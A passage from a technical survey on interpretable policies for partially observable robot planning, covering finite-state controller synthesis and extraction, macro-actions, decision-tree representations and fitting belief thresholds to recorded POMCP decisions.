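We can work out the four-cell grid by hand, counting moves instead of rewards. Let V be the average number of moves to the goal from the top right. The robot makes one move and half the time has to try again, so V = 1 + V/2, which gives V = 2. The bottom left also takes 2 moves on average. From the top left, the robot takes an average of 2 moves to reach the top right and 2 more from there, for a total of 4. The robot lands in each cell, including the goal, with probability 1/4, so it needs (4 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2 moves on average.

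Engineers can't do this for a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its memory is a list of continuous numbers, so the chain would have infinitely many states. Instead, they have to run simulations and average the results, which may miss a rare failure.

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use exact evaluation to certify a controller built from a planner that has no guarantees. The planner works by sampling, like POMCP in the previous section, and answers the output queries one at a time. A model checker, a program that computes the properties of such chains, then tests each candidate controller against a safety requirement. If the candidate fails, the algorithm looks for a point where the candidate departs from the planner and learns from the difference. In their example, a robot that sees only the color of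 its cell has to cross a grid without entering a bad one. A four-node controller moves the robot right three times, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the robot has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 of reaching a region where it can stay safe forever.

This is a fairly direct way to turn a search-based planner's policy into a diagram, but the researchers only guarantee that the algorithm will finish if that policy meets the requirement and fits into a finite controller. The algorithm also needs a finite model known in advance, and Nguyen and colleagues' tool robot had no such model of its worker.

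### How small the controllers are

Bork and colleagues tested their method on strategies from Storm, a model checker that explores the beliefs a robot could reach. The learned controllers had between 1 and 64 nodes, and more than 80% had fewer than ten. The largest reduction was on a navigation problem called hallway2, where Storm's strategy had 4,517 states and the learned controller had 12 nodes.

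The 12-node controller differs from Storm's strategy. Storm stops exploring at some depth and marks later decisions as "don't know." The 12-node controller treats these as "don't care," which allows more merging, and earned a reward of 0.06. An exact copy needed 16 nodes and earned 0.05, the same as the original. A 17-node version filled the gaps by choosing randomly among actions the controller already used for the same observation, and earned 0.16. On a problem called network, however, treating "don't know" as "don't care" removed one of five nodes and cut the reward from 160 to 77.

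The main alternative is to search for a controller directly. PAYNT, a tool based on the method in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022), efficiently searches a fixed set of candidate controllers, then moves on to another set if necessary. It starts with a single node and adds memory only when needed. In the comparison by Bork and colleagues, PAYNT's controllers were usually a little smaller, but the learning method was faster on almost every problem. It also produced controllers for seven problems on which PAYNT found none within the one-hour limit. PAYNT's longer search sometimes found a better controller. On the network problem, it took about six minutes to find a three-node controller with a value of 280, while the learning method reached 160 in less than a second.

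A small grid example shows why the results differ. The robot doesn't know its position and has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. PAYNT found a three-node controller that goes right once and then alternates between right and down. Storm's strategy goes right three times and then down forever, which takes at least five nodes to represent. The learning method copies the strategy it receives, so it can't find a simpler one.

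*Search and Explore* (2023) introduced SAYNT, which lets Storm and PAYNT use each other's results. Its best controllers ranged from barely better than those of either tool alone to more than 40% better. A controller's exact value is still only a lower bound on what the best possible policy could achieve, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes of PAYNT.

### Extracting a controller from a neural network

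Storm and PAYNT struggle with very large models because they have to work through huge numbers of beliefs or candidate controllers. Reinforcement learning with a recurrent network handles large models better, but the network's memory is unreadable. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned that memory into nodes. They trained a second, smaller network to compress each memory vector into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s and to reconstruct the vector from the code, and they compressed the observations in the same way. They then inserted these compressors into the original network, retrained the result to imitate the original where necessary, and recorded every change from one code to the next. Each distinct code became a node, and a standard algorithm merged equivalent nodes.

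For the Atari game Pong, this produced a controller with 3 nodes and 10 kinds of observation that still got the maximum score of 21. In Breakout, the best extracted controller scored 423, down from 773. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue, and the extracted controller never did. The compressors reconstructed this rare situation badly, though they had learned to reconstruct common ones well.

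Fidelity is how closely a readable version of a policy reproduces the original's decisions. Average fidelity can mislead, as the Breakout case shows. One missing button press reduced the score by nearly half, but if the researchers had counted matching decisions over the original network's games, it would hardly have changed the percentage.

Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, applies the same idea to much larger planning problems. It trains a recurrent network on simulations of a known POMDP, records the network's observations and actions, and builds a controller from the recordings. The researchers compared two ways of building the controller.

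Alergia, an existing algorithm for learning automata, arranges the recordings in a tree whose branches are different sequences of events. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference in what the network did afterwards. The designer can't easily control how many nodes remain.

The other method trains a new network to imitate the recorded actions, but gives it a memory that can hold only one of a fixed number of nodes. Choosing a single node is an abrupt step, and training works by small adjustments, so the researchers use a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax. If p holds the network's scores for the nodes and g is random noise, the memory during training is

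softmax((p + g)/τ)

which is a blend of nodes. As training lowers the temperature τ, the blend gets closer to a single node. Afterwards, the program feeds every combination of node and observation through the network and writes down the action and next-node probabilities, which form the finished controller.

The table gives average results over ten training runs, with the average number of nodes in brackets. SAYNT ran once because its result doesn't vary. For the first three problems the value is a total reward, and for the last two it is the probability of reaching a target.

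| Problem | Network | Alergia controller | Gumbel-softmax controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) | −36.91 |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) | −16.12 |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) | 0.40 |

Extraction reduced performance only slightly on these problems, and on the largest ones the controllers performed much better than SAYNT's. The controllers' values are exact, while the network's are estimated from simulation.

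These figures compare rewards, though, and two policies can earn the same reward while making different decisions. If the robot still runs on the network and the controller is only a post-hoc explanation, a teammate who relies on the diagram will expect the wrong action whenever the two choose different actions.

### One controller for a whole family of models

An exact value is exact only for the model that went into the calculation. For the tool robot, each of the six possible tool orders is a different model. A hidden-model POMDP represents such a situation as a finite family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities T_i and rewards R_i. One member of the family is the true model, and the robot doesn't know which. A single controller has to serve them all, and its robust value is its value in the worst case:

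J(controller) = minᵢ Vᵢ(s₀, n₀)

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with a robot that must cross a small, windy grid. An obstacle is in one of three locations, and the robot can sense only whether the obstacle is in its current row. A controller designed for one location averaged at least one collision in at least one of the other two. A two-node controller designed for all three used its memory to identify the obstacle's location, and its worst-case value corresponds to at most a 2% chance of a collision.

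Their algorithm finds the member of the family where the current controller does worst, improves the controller on that member, and repeats. It can handle families of more than 100,000 models by merging the parts that many members share. Lexpop adds each new worst case to the set of models on which it trains its network. On a large problem with moving obstacles, its Gumbel-softmax controllers had an average robust value of −87, compared with −2,114 for the earlier algorithm. This comparison overstates Lexpop's advantage, because Hudák and colleagues had to restrict the earlier algorithm to a single node to make it run. On the two smallest problems, the earlier algorithm did better.

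Extraction is harder in this setting because the memory must track both the hidden state and the clues about which model is true. On the avoid-large problem, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. The imitating network matched the original when it could use continuous memory instead of at most ten nodes, so the memory limit caused the gap.

A robust value is useful to an engineer because it guarantees a minimum average reward with any worker on the list. It doesn't depend on how likely each worker is. Suppose a controller earns 250 with five of the six tool orders and 180 with the sixth. Its robust value is 180 whether the sixth order describes one worker in six or one in a thousand, and it is still 180 after the robot has watched the same worker for a month. A posterior would have changed with the first delivery. The guarantee applies only to averages,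 so a single run can earn less, and it doesn't cover a worker whose habits aren't on the list.

A teammate can still use the separate values for each model to judge when to ask what the robot currently believes. There is good reason to ask when the values are far apart, but little when they are nearly equal, because model uncertainty then hardly affects the result. The current node may offer a hint, as in the windy grid, where it reflects what the robot has found out about the obstacle, but it doesn't come with a probability.

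### Whether few nodes make a controller readable

Bork and colleagues argue that their controllers are explainable because they are small and mostly deterministic, but they didn't test this on readers. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that shrinking a controller can make it harder to understand. The algorithm merges nodes in a way that preserves the controller's behavior, regardless of what the nodes mean to a person. In a minimal controller for Pong, a single node covered moments of the game that looked quite different to a person watching.

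They therefore went back to the unmerged controller, which had several hundred nodes, and simplified only the drawing. They replaced each unbranched sequence of nodes with one arrow and combined parallel arrows. In Pong, this left a single decision point, where the policy chose between three loops. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When they removed two of the loops, the score stayed the same.

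In the minimal diagram, the Pong policy appears to react to the screen and need no memory. The larger diagram shows that the policy could play a fixed sequence of moves and ignore the screen. Both diagrams are accurate because Pong was deterministic in these experiments, so the screen and the time step carried the same information. A teammate who had seen only the minimal diagram would have expected the policy to adapt to a change in the game.

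The method also has limits. Danesh and colleagues designed it for researchers and experienced practitioners, and it worked less well when chance played a larger part. In a simulated moon landing, pruning left 184 decision points in one controller and 230 in another. Minimal versions had 41 and 19 nodes, but both scored lower, and the second controller's score fell from 205 to 147.

Even when a controller's nodes make sense, most of its detail may be inside them. The evade-n17 problem has about 158,000 possible observations, and its Gumbel-softmax controller has three nodes, the limit Hudák and colleagues set in advance. The tiger controller also has three nodes, but it only has to tell two noises apart, so it fits in a short list. The evade-n17 controller needs an entry for every combination of node and observation, up to 474,000 in all, each with probabilities for the action and the next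 node. Its diagram would have three circles, but the labels on the arrows between them would fill thousands of pages.

One way to shorten the labels is to group the observations before learning the controller. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) clusters recordings of robots' camera images and movements, then runs an algorithm similar to L*. Another way is to keep all the observations and replace each node's table with a decision tree that tests a few of their features.

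## High-level actions and decision trees inside the controller

Decision trees can shorten the labels in a controller's diagram, but they don't reduce the number of decisions the controller makes. Engineers can reduce that number by giving the robot higher-level actions to choose from.

### Macro-actions

A macro-action is a high-level action, such as fetching a tool, that runs many low-level steps until a stopping condition holds. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, define it as a triple ⟨β, I, π⟩:

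- I is the starting condition. It lists the histories of earlier macro-actions and their results after which the robot may choose this one.
- π is the inner policy. It picks low-level actions, such as turning the wheels, from what the robot has seen since the macro-action began.
- β is the stopping condition. It gives the probability that the macro-action ends now, given the same low-level history.

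For a macro-action that drives to the storeroom, the initiation set I might let the robot start anywhere, the policy π would steer it, and the termination probability β would equal 1 once the robot was inside the room or stuck. An ordinary action is a macro-action that always stops after one step.

*Policy search for multi-robot coordination under uncertainty* (Amato, Konidaris and colleagues, 2016) puts macro-actions into finite-state controllers. The test team had a robot bartender and two robot waiters serving three rooms. Each robot has its own controller, which changes node only when the robot's current macro-action ends. A trip to the storeroom is therefore one decision in the diagram, however many motor commands it needs. The tables are also shorter, because the policy inside each macro-action handles the observations that matter only for steering.

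A small set of actions and observations also makes it easier to search for a controller. At each node, the planner chooses a macro-action and a next node for each possible observation. With 3 macro-actions, 4 observations and 5 nodes, there are 3⁴ × 5⁴ = 50,625 ways to fill in one node for one robot, and about 2.6 billion ways to fill in one node for each of two robots. The planner therefore extends one robot's controller at a time.

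Amato and colleagues call these controllers "much easier to interpret" than policy trees, which branch on every possible history. Their experiments tested the planner and the robots, but not how well people could interpret the controllers. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) had already turned macro-action plans into finite-state machines that robots could run.

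The best policy built from a given set of macro-actions may earn less reward than the best policy overall, because the robot can't do anything that the designer left out of the set.

### Finishing at different times

In the simplest models of teamwork, every member takes one action at each time step. Macro-actions take different amounts of time, so team members finish at different moments. Making everyone wait for the slowest would be inefficient, and an aircraft can't stop in midair to wait. Each robot therefore chooses a new macro-action as soon as its current one ends.

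Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2019), in *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to train neural networks under these conditions. The value of choosing macro-action m after history h is

Q(h, m) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) + γ^τ V(h′)]

Here τ is the number of time steps m lasts, the r's are the rewards during that time, and V(h′) is the value of the resulting history. All rewards that come after a slow macro-action count for less.

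When a single network controls the whole team, it gets a new decision to learn from whenever any robot finishes a macro-action. Most of the robots are usually still busy at that point, so Xiao and colleagues keep the unfinished macro-actions fixed when estimating what comes next, rather than assuming that every robot picks a new one. In a task where two robots push boxes, this made no difference on a 4 × 4 grid, where macro-actions were short and often ended together, but it clearly helped on a 30 × 30 grid.

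A worker trying to predict a robot can make the same mistake. The robot makes its next decision when its own macro-action ends, which may be halfway through the worker's current step. In Xiao and colleagues' simulated warehouse, each step of the worker's assembly job took 18 time steps. A Fetch robot needed 6 to find a tool and 4 to hand it over, so it could make two decisions while the worker was on a single step.

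Xiao, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net*, later ran policies of this kind on a team of real robots. They trained the robots together, but each then acted on its own policy. A person on such a team would need an explanation of every robot's policy.

### What a macro-action hides

In the simulated warehouse, two Turtlebots carried tools from the Fetch robot to the worker. In one run, a Turtlebot that already had a tool waited at the table for the last one, because it could deliver both sooner than its teammate could come back for the second. While it waited, its macro-action was Get_Tool. When the researchers raised the robots' speed from 0.6 to 0.8, the same policy sent that Turtlebot off immediately with one tool. A worker who saw the label "Get_Tool" above a stationary robot with a tool in its basket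 might reasonably think it had broken down. Because the policy was a recurrent network, the worker could see which macro-action the robot had chosen but not why.

The label can also hide a failure. Get_Tool ended when the Turtlebot received a tool or after 10 time steps, whichever came first, so a diagram with only one arrow leaving Get_Tool doesn't distinguish success from failure. Similarly, if the Fetch robot chose Search_Tool when both waiting spots on the table were full, it froze for 6 time steps, during which a display would have shown it as searching.

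The designer decides how much information the controller receives when a macro-action ends. Amato and colleagues (2019) point out that reporting only which stopping condition occurred loses a lot of information. Passing on the full low-level history keeps that information but brings back the long labels. They leave the best choice as an open problem. For a human teammate, a sensible minimum would be a separate arrow for each way the macro-action can fail and a display of how long the macro-action has been running.

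The controller also can't respond to new events during a macro-action. If the worker asks for sandpaper while the robot is fetching the clamp, the controller stays at the same node until the trip ends, unless the designer has made such a request a stopping condition.

### One tree for actions and one for switches

Even with macro-actions, a node may need a table with thousands of rows if the robot can make many different observations. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) replace these tables with decision trees in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*. Each node gets an action tree, which gives the robot's next action, and a switch tree, which gives the next node. Azeem and colleagues consider the switches harder to read than the actions. A switch can depend on the observations before and after the action, so its table has a row for each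 pair.

An algorithm builds each tree from the rows of the table:

1. It considers every available yes-or-no question about the observation, such as whether the robot can go left.
2. Each question splits the rows into two groups. The algorithm measures how mixed the answers in each group are by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of rows with a given answer. It chooses the question that gives the lowest total.
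3. It repeats this within each group and stops when all the rows in a group have the same answer.

The table already covers every case that matters, so the trees are meant to fit it perfectly, although in machine learning a tree that fits every example usually does badly on new ones. The trees reproduce the controller's decisions exactly, including its faults. If the controller was extracted from a neural network, they also reproduce any differences between the two.

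Azeem and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse can't tell apart cells with the same walls, which the researchers show in the same color. Its controller has two nodes. At the first, the mouse goes up from blue cells and left from yellow or cyan ones. When it reaches a green or white cell, it switches to the second node, where it goes right from green or yellow and down from white or blue. Its action in a blue or yellow cell therefore depends on which node the controller is in. None of the decision trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so that observation has no effect on the policy. This is hard to see in the tables.

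### The refueling rover

In a harder example, a rover must cross a 6 × 6 grid from the northwest corner, (1, 1), to the southeast corner, (6, 6), without entering (5, 5). It starts with 8 units of fuel, uses one per move, and can refuel at the start and at (3, 3). The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes carries it two cells. The rover doesn't know its coordinates, but it can sense adjacent walls, its approximate fuel level and whether it is at a refueling station.

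The controller has five nodes. Written as tables, it has 50 rows for actions and 555 for switches. The action trees have 39 nodes in total and the switch trees have 45, counting both questions and answers.

The trees for the first node amount to a few simple rules. The rover refuels whenever it can. From the corner it goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall. Once it has refueled at (3, 3), it switches to another node and goes south to the edge of the grid, then east to the goal.

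These sentences state the rules completely, but Azeem and colleagues don't consider them an explanation. They had to work out themselves that the rover's behavior amounts to "we are going in circles." They say they could do this from the trees but not from the original tables.

The rover goes in circles because it is trying to land on the refueling station at (3, 3). Without slipping, it needs 10 moves to cross the grid but has fuel for only 8, so it has to refuel at this station, which is 6 moves from the goal. One move south and one move east normally take it to (2, 2), and it lands on (3, 3) only if it slips both times. If it doesn't, it returns to the corner, refuels and tries again. The circling can look like a fault to someone reading the trees, because they contain none of this reasoning. The reader has to work it out from the size of the fuel tank, the positions of the stations and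 the way the rover slips.

### How much smaller the trees are

Azeem and colleagues tested the method on two sets of problems. In the first, the policy must reach its goal with certainty. The second has more general objectives and uses controllers built with Bork and colleagues' learning method. The table gives the average number of table rows per tree node.

| Problems | Switches | Actions |
|---|---|---|
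| Goal reached with certainty (11 problems) | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, with skip transitions | 16.37 | 1.87 |
| General objectives (29 problems) | 5.54 | 1.66 |

These are geometric means, and a few extreme cases raise the last figure for switches. Three of the 29 controllers have only one node, so they never switch. One of them, for the network-prio problem, has a switch table of 4,912 rows that all have the same result, so its tree is a single node. Without those three controllers, the mean falls to about 3.8. The median for all 29 is 2.89.

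The action trees are often no smaller than the tables. One controller for a rock-sampling problem has 627 rows of actions, but its action trees have 740 nodes. Some switch trees are much smaller than their tables but still far too large to read. For one pursuit problem, 176,714 rows became 19,551 tree nodes, spread over five controller nodes.

Skip transitions rely on how the solver builds policies that are certain to reach a goal. It works backward from the goal in rounds, adding a node in each, so a late node may need arrows to all the earlier ones. With skip transitions, each node has an arrow only to the node before it. To reach an earlier node, the controller moves back one node at a time, and the robot takes no physical action until it arrives. In Azeem and colleagues' example with ten nodes, skip transitions reduce the number of labels the switch trees must distinguish from 45 to 18.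 But on another version of the pursuit problem, the switch trees grew from 11,421 nodes to 14,157. A reader also has to follow several jumps to find out what the robot will do next.

All these figures measure size, which Azeem and colleagues use as a proxy for explainability. They support this choice with their own reading of a few cases and did not test it on other readers. (A later section covers experiments in which people used trees.) Two of their cases show why size isn't enough. In one, a robot can sense only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. Each action tree is a single answer, such as "west," which is as small as a tree can be. The trees explain almost nothing, because the controller works by counting steps as it moves from node to node.

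The other case is a policy for diagnosing and treating heart disease. Its first node is easy to follow. It starts with an electrocardiogram, continues with other tests or medication, and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later nodes choose between treatments at random, because the solver, Storm, assigned random choices to the situations it didn't explore. The trees reproduce these choices exactly, although no medical reasoning lies behind them. Azeem and colleagues suggest combining such a policy with a human expert's judgment.

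Trees put the most informative questions near the top, an advantage that a size measure does not capture. A reader can therefore start with the common cases or cut off the lower branches. The shortened tree is no longer exact, and the cases it loses are likely to be the rare ones.

### Amato and Marsella's plan for readable controllers

Amato and Marsella's project at Northeastern University planned to combine controllers, macro-actions and Bayesian learning for human-robot teams. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it under award 2024790. According to the award's abstract, people would be able to understand the resulting models and policies, and the robots could share them with people during or after a task.

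In a 2021 poster, Amato and Marsella wrote that general approaches to interpretable reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction didn't exist. They planned to start by deriving high-level finite-state controllers from their Bayesian learning methods and marking the macro-action the robot was carrying out. They would then look for representations that helped people more, and update these representations as the robot learned. They would also give the robot's teammates its beliefs and uncertainty estimates, which Bayesian learning already produces. People would help define the goals of the macro-actions, and both people and robots would report progress toward them.

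Amato and Marsella's plan depended on developing what they called the first hierarchical Bayesian deep reinforcement learning methods for POMDPs. Xiao's methods handled macro-actions but weren't Bayesian.

The project's later reports describe progress mainly on learning. In slides from April 2022, Amato and Marsella reported a multi-robot learning method that avoids collisions during training, along with early work on modeling trust. They mentioned interpretability only in the general plan. In their 2023 poster, they repeated that general approaches didn't exist and wrote that the project "will develop" interpretable representations and uncertainty estimates. They no longer mentioned finite-state controllers or marking the current macro-action in that part of the poster. The results they presented covered how quickly and how well robots learn.

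NSF's public repository lists three papers under the award. One is BADDr, and the other two are about training a robot in a simulator that reveals the hidden state, so that the robot can later act without seeing that state. Nguyen and colleagues also credit the award for their experiments with real robots, but their paper isn't on the list. None of the four papers is about interpretability. The public record contains a plan for readable controllers, but no example of one and no test with people. The list is incomplete, so the project may have produced other work.

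### A controller for the tool task, drawn by hand

Nguyen and colleagues published no controller for their tool-delivery task. The one below is a hand-drawn illustration of what such a diagram might contain. No algorithm produced it, and it may not be the best plan.

The robot has a macro-action for fetching each tool and another for delivering. C, S and T stand for clamp, sandpaper and tape measure, so CTS means the worker needs the clamp first, then the tape measure, then the sandpaper. Delivering ends when the basket is empty or when the worker is waiting for a tool that isn't in it. The illustration assumes the robot can tell when the worker is waiting.

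| Node | Orders still possible | What the robot does | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CST, CTS, SCT, STC, TCS, TSC (1/6 each) | Fetches the clamp and delivers | 2 if the worker takes it (1/3), 3 if not (2/3) |
| 2 | CST, CTS (1/2 each) | Fetches the sandpaper and delivers | 4 if the worker takes it (1/2), 5 if not (1/2) |
| 3 | SCT, STC, TCS, TSC (1/4 each) | Keeps the clamp, fetches both other tools and delivers | End |
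| 4 | CST (1) | Fetches the tape measure and delivers | End |
| 5 | CTS (1) | Keeps the sandpaper, fetches the tape measure and delivers | End |

The trees for node 1 would be very small. The action tree tests only whether the clamp is in the basket. If it is, the robot delivers; otherwise, it fetches the clamp. The switch tree first tests whether the robot is in the workroom. If it isn't, the controller stays at node 1. If it is, the controller moves to node 2 when the basket is empty and node 3 when it is full.

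Suppose a display shows that the robot is at node 3 and "fetching sandpaper." The worker can see that the robot has ruled out the clamp as the first tool, considers the other two equally likely to come first, and will bring both. If the worker needs only the tape measure, the worker can say so now. At node 2, the same label would mean that the robot is about to return with only the sandpaper.

The robot could carry out this plan with a single-node controller, because the room it is in, the contents of its basket and the worker's current step determine every action. An algorithm that minimizes controllers would therefore merge the five nodes and remove the beliefs that make the diagram useful to the worker.

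The diagram grows quickly with the number of tools. Four tools can come in 24 orders, five in 120 and six in 720, so the label on the first node soon becomes unreadable. Listing only the probability that each tool is needed next would shorten the label to five numbers for five tools, but it would leave out what the robot expects after that. The illustration needs only five nodes because the robot always tries the clamp first. The number of nodes also grows with the number of tools. A diagram with a node for every sequence of tools the worker might have taken so far, excluding the finished job, would need 10 nodes for three tools, 41 for four and 206 for five.

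The probabilities in the table also apply only to the robot's first job with a new worker. Suppose the worker uses the tools in the order CST, and the robot then gives that order a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.06. The probability that the worker takes the clamp at node 1 rises from 1/3 to 0.76, and the probability of CST at node 2 rises from 1/2 to about 0.92. Once the robot is certain of the order, nodes 3 and 5 disappear, and the diagram becomes a sequence of three deliveries.

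The actions may change as well as the numbers. Nguyen and colleagues' robot changed its delivery plan in each of the first three episodes, so an accurate diagram would have changed each time. Someone would have had to extract a new controller from the planner after each episode and point out the changes to the worker.

An engineer could avoid redrawing the diagram by including everything the robot might learn. But if the worker's order can vary from job to job, the robot has to tally how often it has seen each of the six orders. After ten jobs there are 3,003 possible tallies, and each could need its own version of the five nodes.

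## Rules that state what the robot does and at which belief

Diagrams and trees describe a whole policy, and the ones for the tool robot would need redrawing after every episode. A worker often has a single question, such as when the robot goes to the storeroom, and one sentence can answer it.

### Answering questions from a log

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that writes sentences explaining a robot's behavior. It logs what the robot does in each state and describes the states with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements that a programmer has paired with everyday phrases. To answer "When do you do X?", the system collects the states in which the robot did X and looks for a short combination of predicates that is true in those states and no others.

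Suppose the tool robot has three predicates: it is in the workroom (W), its basket is empty (E) and the worker is waiting (H). In the log, it drives to the storeroom in three of the eight possible combinations:

- W, E and H
- W, E and not H
- W, not E and H

The first two differ only in H, so they merge into "W and E." The first and third differ only in E, so they merge into "W and H." So the answer is "I go to the storeroom when I am in the workroom and either my basket is empty or the worker is waiting." This procedure is called Boolean minimization, and engineers also use it to simplify electronic circuits.

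To answer "Why didn't you do X?", the system compares the current state with similar states in which the robot does X and reports the predicates that differ. For example, if the robot stays in the workroom with a tool in its basket while the worker is busy, the answer is that the basket isn't empty and the worker isn't waiting.

Hayes and Shah applied the method to hand-written controllers and to policies from reinforcement learning, including neural networks. The method can explain an action only if the logged state contains the reason for it. The tool robot collected different numbers of tools in different episodes, although every episode began with the same scene. The method would give the same answer to "When do you collect three tools?" and "When do you collect one?", because no predicate about the visible scene distinguishes the episodes.

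A programmer could add a predicate about the belief, such as "the probability that the worker needs the clamp first is at least 0.9." This works if the robot's behavior changes at 0.9. If it changes at 0.7, the robot will collect a single tool in some states where the predicate is true and in some where it is false, so the answer will again be unclear.

Recent work has made the rules more expressive without solving this problem. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules with variables from recorded pairs of states and actions. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar rules to guide training on large tasks. Experts write these rules, or an agent learns them on smaller tasks. In a game with doors and keys, for example, a rule can test whether two objects have the same color. The rules in both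 papers still describe visible states.

### Where a belief threshold comes from

A solver's α-vectors, which list each contingency plan's value in every hidden state, determine where a policy over beliefs changes its action. At belief b, the robot follows the plan with the highest average over those states:

V(b) = max over α of Σₛ α(s) b(s)

In the tiger problem, let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door earns 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right, so its α-vector is (10, −100) and its value is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. If the agent has only one action left, listening is worth −1, so opening the right-hand door is better when p is above 0.9.

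Now suppose the agent has two actions left and the game ends when it opens a door. One plan is to listen, open the right-hand door if the noise comes from the left, and otherwise listen again. If the tiger is on the left, this earns −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35 on average. If the tiger is on the right, it earns −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85. After the solver discards every plan that is never best, five remain:

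| Plan | Tiger on left | Tiger on right | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left-hand door | −100 | 10 | below 0.031 |
| Listen, then open the left-hand door if the noise is from the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.031 to 0.386 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.386 to 0.614 |
| Listen, then open the right-hand door if the noise is from the left, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.614 to 0.969 |
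| Open the right-hand door | 10 | −100 | above 0.969 |

The three middle plans all start with listening, so the agent's next action follows a short rule: open the right-hand door if the belief is above 0.969, open the left-hand door if it is below 0.031, and otherwise listen. The upper threshold is higher than the 0.9 that applies with one action left because the agent can now use what it hears. The α-vectors also show how the threshold depends on the rewards. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 50 points instead of 100, the threshold with one action left would fall from 0.9 to about 0.82.

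This works because a belief over two states is a single number, so the boundary between two plans is a point. With more states, the boundary is a condition on a weighted sum of all the probabilities. For the six tool orders, it would have six weights and would rarely match a phrase such as "fairly sure about the clamp." POMCP, the search-based planner behind the tool robot, doesn't produce α-vectors, so anyone who wants a threshold for such a robot has to recover it from the robot's decisions.

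### Fitting a threshold to recorded decisions

In *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020), an expert writes a rule template, such as "do A when the probability of S is at least x," and a solver finds the x that best fits a record of POMCP's beliefs and actions.

Suppose the template is "fetch only the sandpaper when the probability that the worker needs it next is at least x," and the record contains five decisions. The robot fetched only the sandpaper at probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.60, and did something else at 0.91 and 0.85. If x is 0.93, the rule matches every decision except the one at 0.60. Lowering x to 0.60 would fix that mismatch but create two others, at 0.91 and 0.85, so the solver chooses 0.93.

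Each recorded decision adds one condition, that the robot's belief should satisfy the rule exactly when the robot took the action. The solver breaks as few conditions as possible, and if several thresholds tie, it picks the one closest to the recorded beliefs. The expert can also impose strict requirements, such as that x be at least 0.9.

Some decisions will break the rule only because the rule is a simplification. To find the serious exceptions, Mazzi and colleagues generate random beliefs that satisfy the rule and measure how far the robot's belief was from the nearest one. They use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

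H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √(Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

If the distance is at least a chosen cutoff, the method flags the decision as unexpected.

They first tested the method on the tiger problem, deliberately giving POMCP too small a value for the range of possible rewards, which makes it stop exploring too early. In one record with a badly wrong value, the fitted rule was to listen when neither side had a probability above 0.847 of hiding the treasure, and to open a door when its probability was at least 0.966. Of 2,659 decisions, 1,058 broke the rule, and the method flagged 637 of those. In one flagged decision, the agent opened a door with a probability of only 0.5 that the treasure was behind it. The method didn't flag a decision to listen at 0.8471, which was barely over the limit.

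The rule doesn't specify an action for beliefs between 0.847 and 0.966, because the record contains none in that range. A second noise from the same side moves the agent's belief past it. The fitted numbers therefore show which beliefs occurred, and the policy could switch anywhere between them.

The researchers used an exact solution of the tiger problem to determine which decisions were actually wrong. They scored the flags with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The table compares the rule-based method with isolation forest, a general technique for detecting anomalies.

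| Share of wrong decisions | F1, rule-based method | F1, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 24% | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the rule-based method had an expert's description of good behavior. Both methods' settings were also tuned on records whose errors were known, and such records are seldom available outside small problems.

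The second test was closer to robotics. A simulated robot drives along a path of eight segments, each of which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. That makes 3⁸ = 6,561 hidden states, too many for an exact solution. Going faster earns more but makes a collision more likely. The expert's template covers only the top speed and only the current segment. The fitted rule allows top speed if any one of these conditions holds:

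- The probability that the segment is clear is at least 0.910.
- The probability that it is heavily obstructed is at most 0.013.
- The probability that it is clear is at least 0.838, and the probability that it is lightly obstructed is at least 0.132.

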